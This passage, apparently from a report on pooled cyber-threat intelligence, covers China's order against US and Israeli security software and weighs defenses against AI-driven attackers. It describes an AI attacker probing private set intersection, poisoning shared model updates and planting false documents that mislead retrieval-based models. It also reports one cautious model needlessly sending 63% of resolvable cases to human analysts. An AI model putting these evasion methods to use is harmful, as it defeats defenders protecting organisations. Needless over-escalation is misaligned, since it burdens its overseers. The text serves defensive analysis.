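In January 2026, Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to three unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The list included Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and CrowdStrike. The authorities were concerned that the software could send confidential information abroad. Pooled detection depends on customers sending data to the vendor, so a government that distrusts the vendor has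 reason to object.

The United States did much the same to Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It removed Kaspersky's software from government networks in 2017 and banned its sale nationwide in 2024.

The Chinese order probably changed less than the list of companies suggests. Reuters could not establish how many companies received it. CrowdStrike, Recorded Future and Claroty said they didn't sell in China, so their telemetry already left out most Chinese victims. Other companies on the list, such as Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, have several offices there and more to lose.

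The model of the race gives a rough idea of the damage from a split. Suppose 100,000 targets fall into two equal pools that share nothing, an AI attacks both at the same pace, and the other invented values are unchanged. Each pool then needs its own first warning.

| Attacker | Attempts stopped, one pool | Attempts stopped, two pools |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts double every 10 minutes; one in 1,000 reported; 10 minutes to protection | 19,600 | 19,200 |
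| Attempts double every week; one in 20,000 reported; one day to protection | about 15,600 | about 11,200 |

The split hardly matters against the fast attacker, because each pool recognizes the attack after about 1,000 attempts. It removes more than a quarter of the benefit against the quiet attacker. An AI could do even better by attacking one pool first and learning from its mistakes before moving to the other.

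Anyone in China can still read a CVE entry or CISA's KEV catalog, and anyone in the United States can still read a Chinese company's published research. The split between the two countries mostly affects telemetry and private warnings, which are usually the earliest evidence of a new attack.

### What the defenses cost

**Independent confirmation.** Recipients can't test most warnings the way they can test Vigilante's self-certifying alerts, but they can wait until a second organization reports the same thing. On average, this doubles the number of attempts before the first usable warning, which delays it by one doubling time. With the values in the table, splitting the pool in two happens to cause the same delay. The delay is short for the fast attacker, but it gives the quiet attacker an extra week.

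The loss could be much greater in practice, because such confirmations are rare in STIX data and a strict rule would hold back nearly everything. It would also hold back every indicator that the AI used against only one victim. Two reports aren't independent if the attacker wrote both. Park and colleagues found that consulting several sources helped only when at least one of them contained the correct information.

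**Reputation scores.** Jia and colleagues scored each document by how well other documents supported it and how credible its author was. With these scores, the language model stopped calling the attacker's domain benign and instead answered that it didn't know. It also answered correctly in four of five tests with planted falsehoods about known hacking groups. In the fifth, every document it retrieved was false, and it declined to answer. The collection had only about 300 excerpts, so these results demonstrate the method more than they measure how well it works.

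The drawback is that a true report from an unknown author also scores low. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens. A small company that is an AI's first victim will often be an unknown author. An attacker with time to prepare could also build a good reputation by contributing accurate reports for months before sending a false one. Relying only on a fixed list of trusted sources has similar drawbacks, and Shafee and colleagues add that such lists are hard to keep up to date.

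**Cryptographic matching.** Two organizations can use a technique called private set intersection to find out which indicators appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This reduces leaks and may persuade cautious members to take part. But exact matching finds only identical entries, so it misses an attacker that uses a new address for each victim. A match also doesn't show that an entry is true. An AI inside a member organization could submit its own addresses as that member's list and learn from the matches which ones the other side had noticed. Limiting queries would make this harder, but would also slow down honest members.

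Members can also train a shared detection model by contributing model updates instead of raw logs. *Blockchain and AI* (2026) describes this as a way to improve detection without centralizing sensitive data. But the other members can't read the evidence behind an update, so a poisoned one is harder to spot.

**Separate AI models as checkers.** If three models each miss 10% of false warnings and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's mistakes come from a weakness that all three share, all three miss the same warning about 5% of the time, and adding a fourth model would barely help. Park and colleagues' results suggest that shared weaknesses are common, at least for claims that the models can't check.

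A check that uses different evidence is more useful than another model reading the same text. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small open-weight models the verdicts of four attack detectors and falsified some of them. With one falsified verdict, the models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because they declined to answer. With three, it was 13% or lower, and a majority vote was always wrong. When Zhang added a check that compared the raw network traffic with known examples, accuracy with three falsified verdicts rose to between 84% and 88%. A fixed rule using the same check did as well as the models or better, except when three verdicts were falsified.

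The check itself must be reliable. When Zhang mislabeled up to 30% of the check's examples, its errors overruled the four detectors even when all of them were right. The check also depended on examples of known attacks, so it could not confirm a new kind of attack. The traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset, and larger models might handle conflicting evidence better than the small ones tested.

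**Human approval for disruptive blocks.** Someone who runs a hospital network may not be able to tell whether a warning is genuine, but does know whether the hospital can manage without the service that would be blocked. People are therefore more useful for judging how much disruption a block would cause than for spotting fake reports. Waiting for approval causes delay, and it accounted for almost all of the remaining time in the financial trial.

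An attacker can increase the delay by sending more warnings that need approval. Cautious AI models can do the same by accident. One of Zhang's models sent people 63% of the cases in which honest detectors disagreed, although simple rules could resolve nearly all of them. Zhang estimates that, at that dataset's traffic levels, such a model would send people about 2,400 unnecessary cases a day. At two minutes each, these would take analysts 80 hours a day to review.
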